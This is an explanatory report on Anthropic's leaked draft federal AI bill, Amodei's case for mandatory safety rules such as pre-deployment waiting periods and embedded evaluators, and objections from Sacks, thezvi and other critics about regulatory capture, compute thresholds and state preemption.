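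Anthropic's draft bill angered safety advocates. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi argues that the company was giving up state laws in exchange for transparency with little enforcement. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who was more generous and called the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. Bullock thought there might be a good reason for this, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse those powers. The worry is more than theoretical, since export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models in June. However, a judge's approval would guard against abuse even if the threshold for blocking a model were lower.

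Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised changes to its draft bill. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the new draft would make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down (statement in thezvi, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

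Even a popular bill would be hard to pass. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, counts 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and of 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump. Wiblin expects Congress to have more success with popular measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, or with provisions added to spending bills that a president can't easily veto.

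In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call on Congress to create a new expert agency instead of relying on laws written for other industries. The agency would also handle competition and data protection, since the same companies often control the cloud computing and search engines that AI depends on. Giving this work to one agency would be more coherent than dividing it among existing ones, but a new agency would take years to build, and frontier models change every few months.

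### Amodei's case for mandatory rules

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in his essay of 30 November that good conduct can spread without a law. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he writes that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But this works only for companies that want the same recruits or customers. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek account of the essay, reports his warning that one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his conclusion: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

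He wants the law to require risk assessments for models that companies use internally as well as for those they release. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. Regulators could block a model's training or use if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

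The waiting period shows why a company might ask for a rule that it does not impose on itself. A developer with a three-month lead would lose it by waiting 90 days alone, but would keep it if every developer waited. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait voluntarily.

Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas. He also says obeying the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. His position on state law is stronger than in the October draft.

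### Sacks's objection and the replies

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that a large laboratory can spread the fixed costs of safety rules over one family of models, but a business with many customised models cannot. If each assessment cost $2 million (an invented figure), the laboratory might pay for one while a company with 30 customised models paid for 30, a total of $60 million.

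Sacks also objects to the computing threshold. Anthropic's draft defined frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his point that today's leading models use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as much. As computing gets cheaper, more start-ups will exceed a fixed threshold.

The most direct reply to Sacks's objection is to exempt small companies. According to Baker Botts, the policy framework behind Anthropic's draft covers only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up below both financial limits would be exempt however much computing power it used. The objection still has some force against a bill that relied on computing power alone, or for a large company with many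 specialised models.

The two sides may be closer than they sound. In an October post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks said some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". But exemptions have a drawback. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and alter.

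The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, questions whether officials can judge AI safety any better than the people building it. Amodei compares his plan to the regulation of aircraft and medicines, but governments have studied crashes and side effects for decades, and he has admitted that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside AI models. This objection is strong against detailed technical rules but weaker against a regulator that checks whether a company ran the tests it promised, or that relies on licensed specialists. Even a government that knows less than the industry can make the industry regulate itself more strictly by threatening to step in, as in DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

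Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, only partly accepts the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because bank supervisors are backed by serious government penalties. He wrote this in September about the voluntary version. Amodei has since proposed a power to block training, which would partly answer Karpf's objection.

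Sacks and thezvi both accuse Anthropic of writing rules to suit itself. Sacks fears rules strict enough to burden smaller competitors, while thezvi fears federal rules that are weak enough to suit Anthropic and displace stricter state laws. A single law could do both, for example by requiring expensive paperwork from everyone while making it almost impossible to stop a dangerous model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic became a public company two weeks before the essay, so it also has new shareholders to consider.
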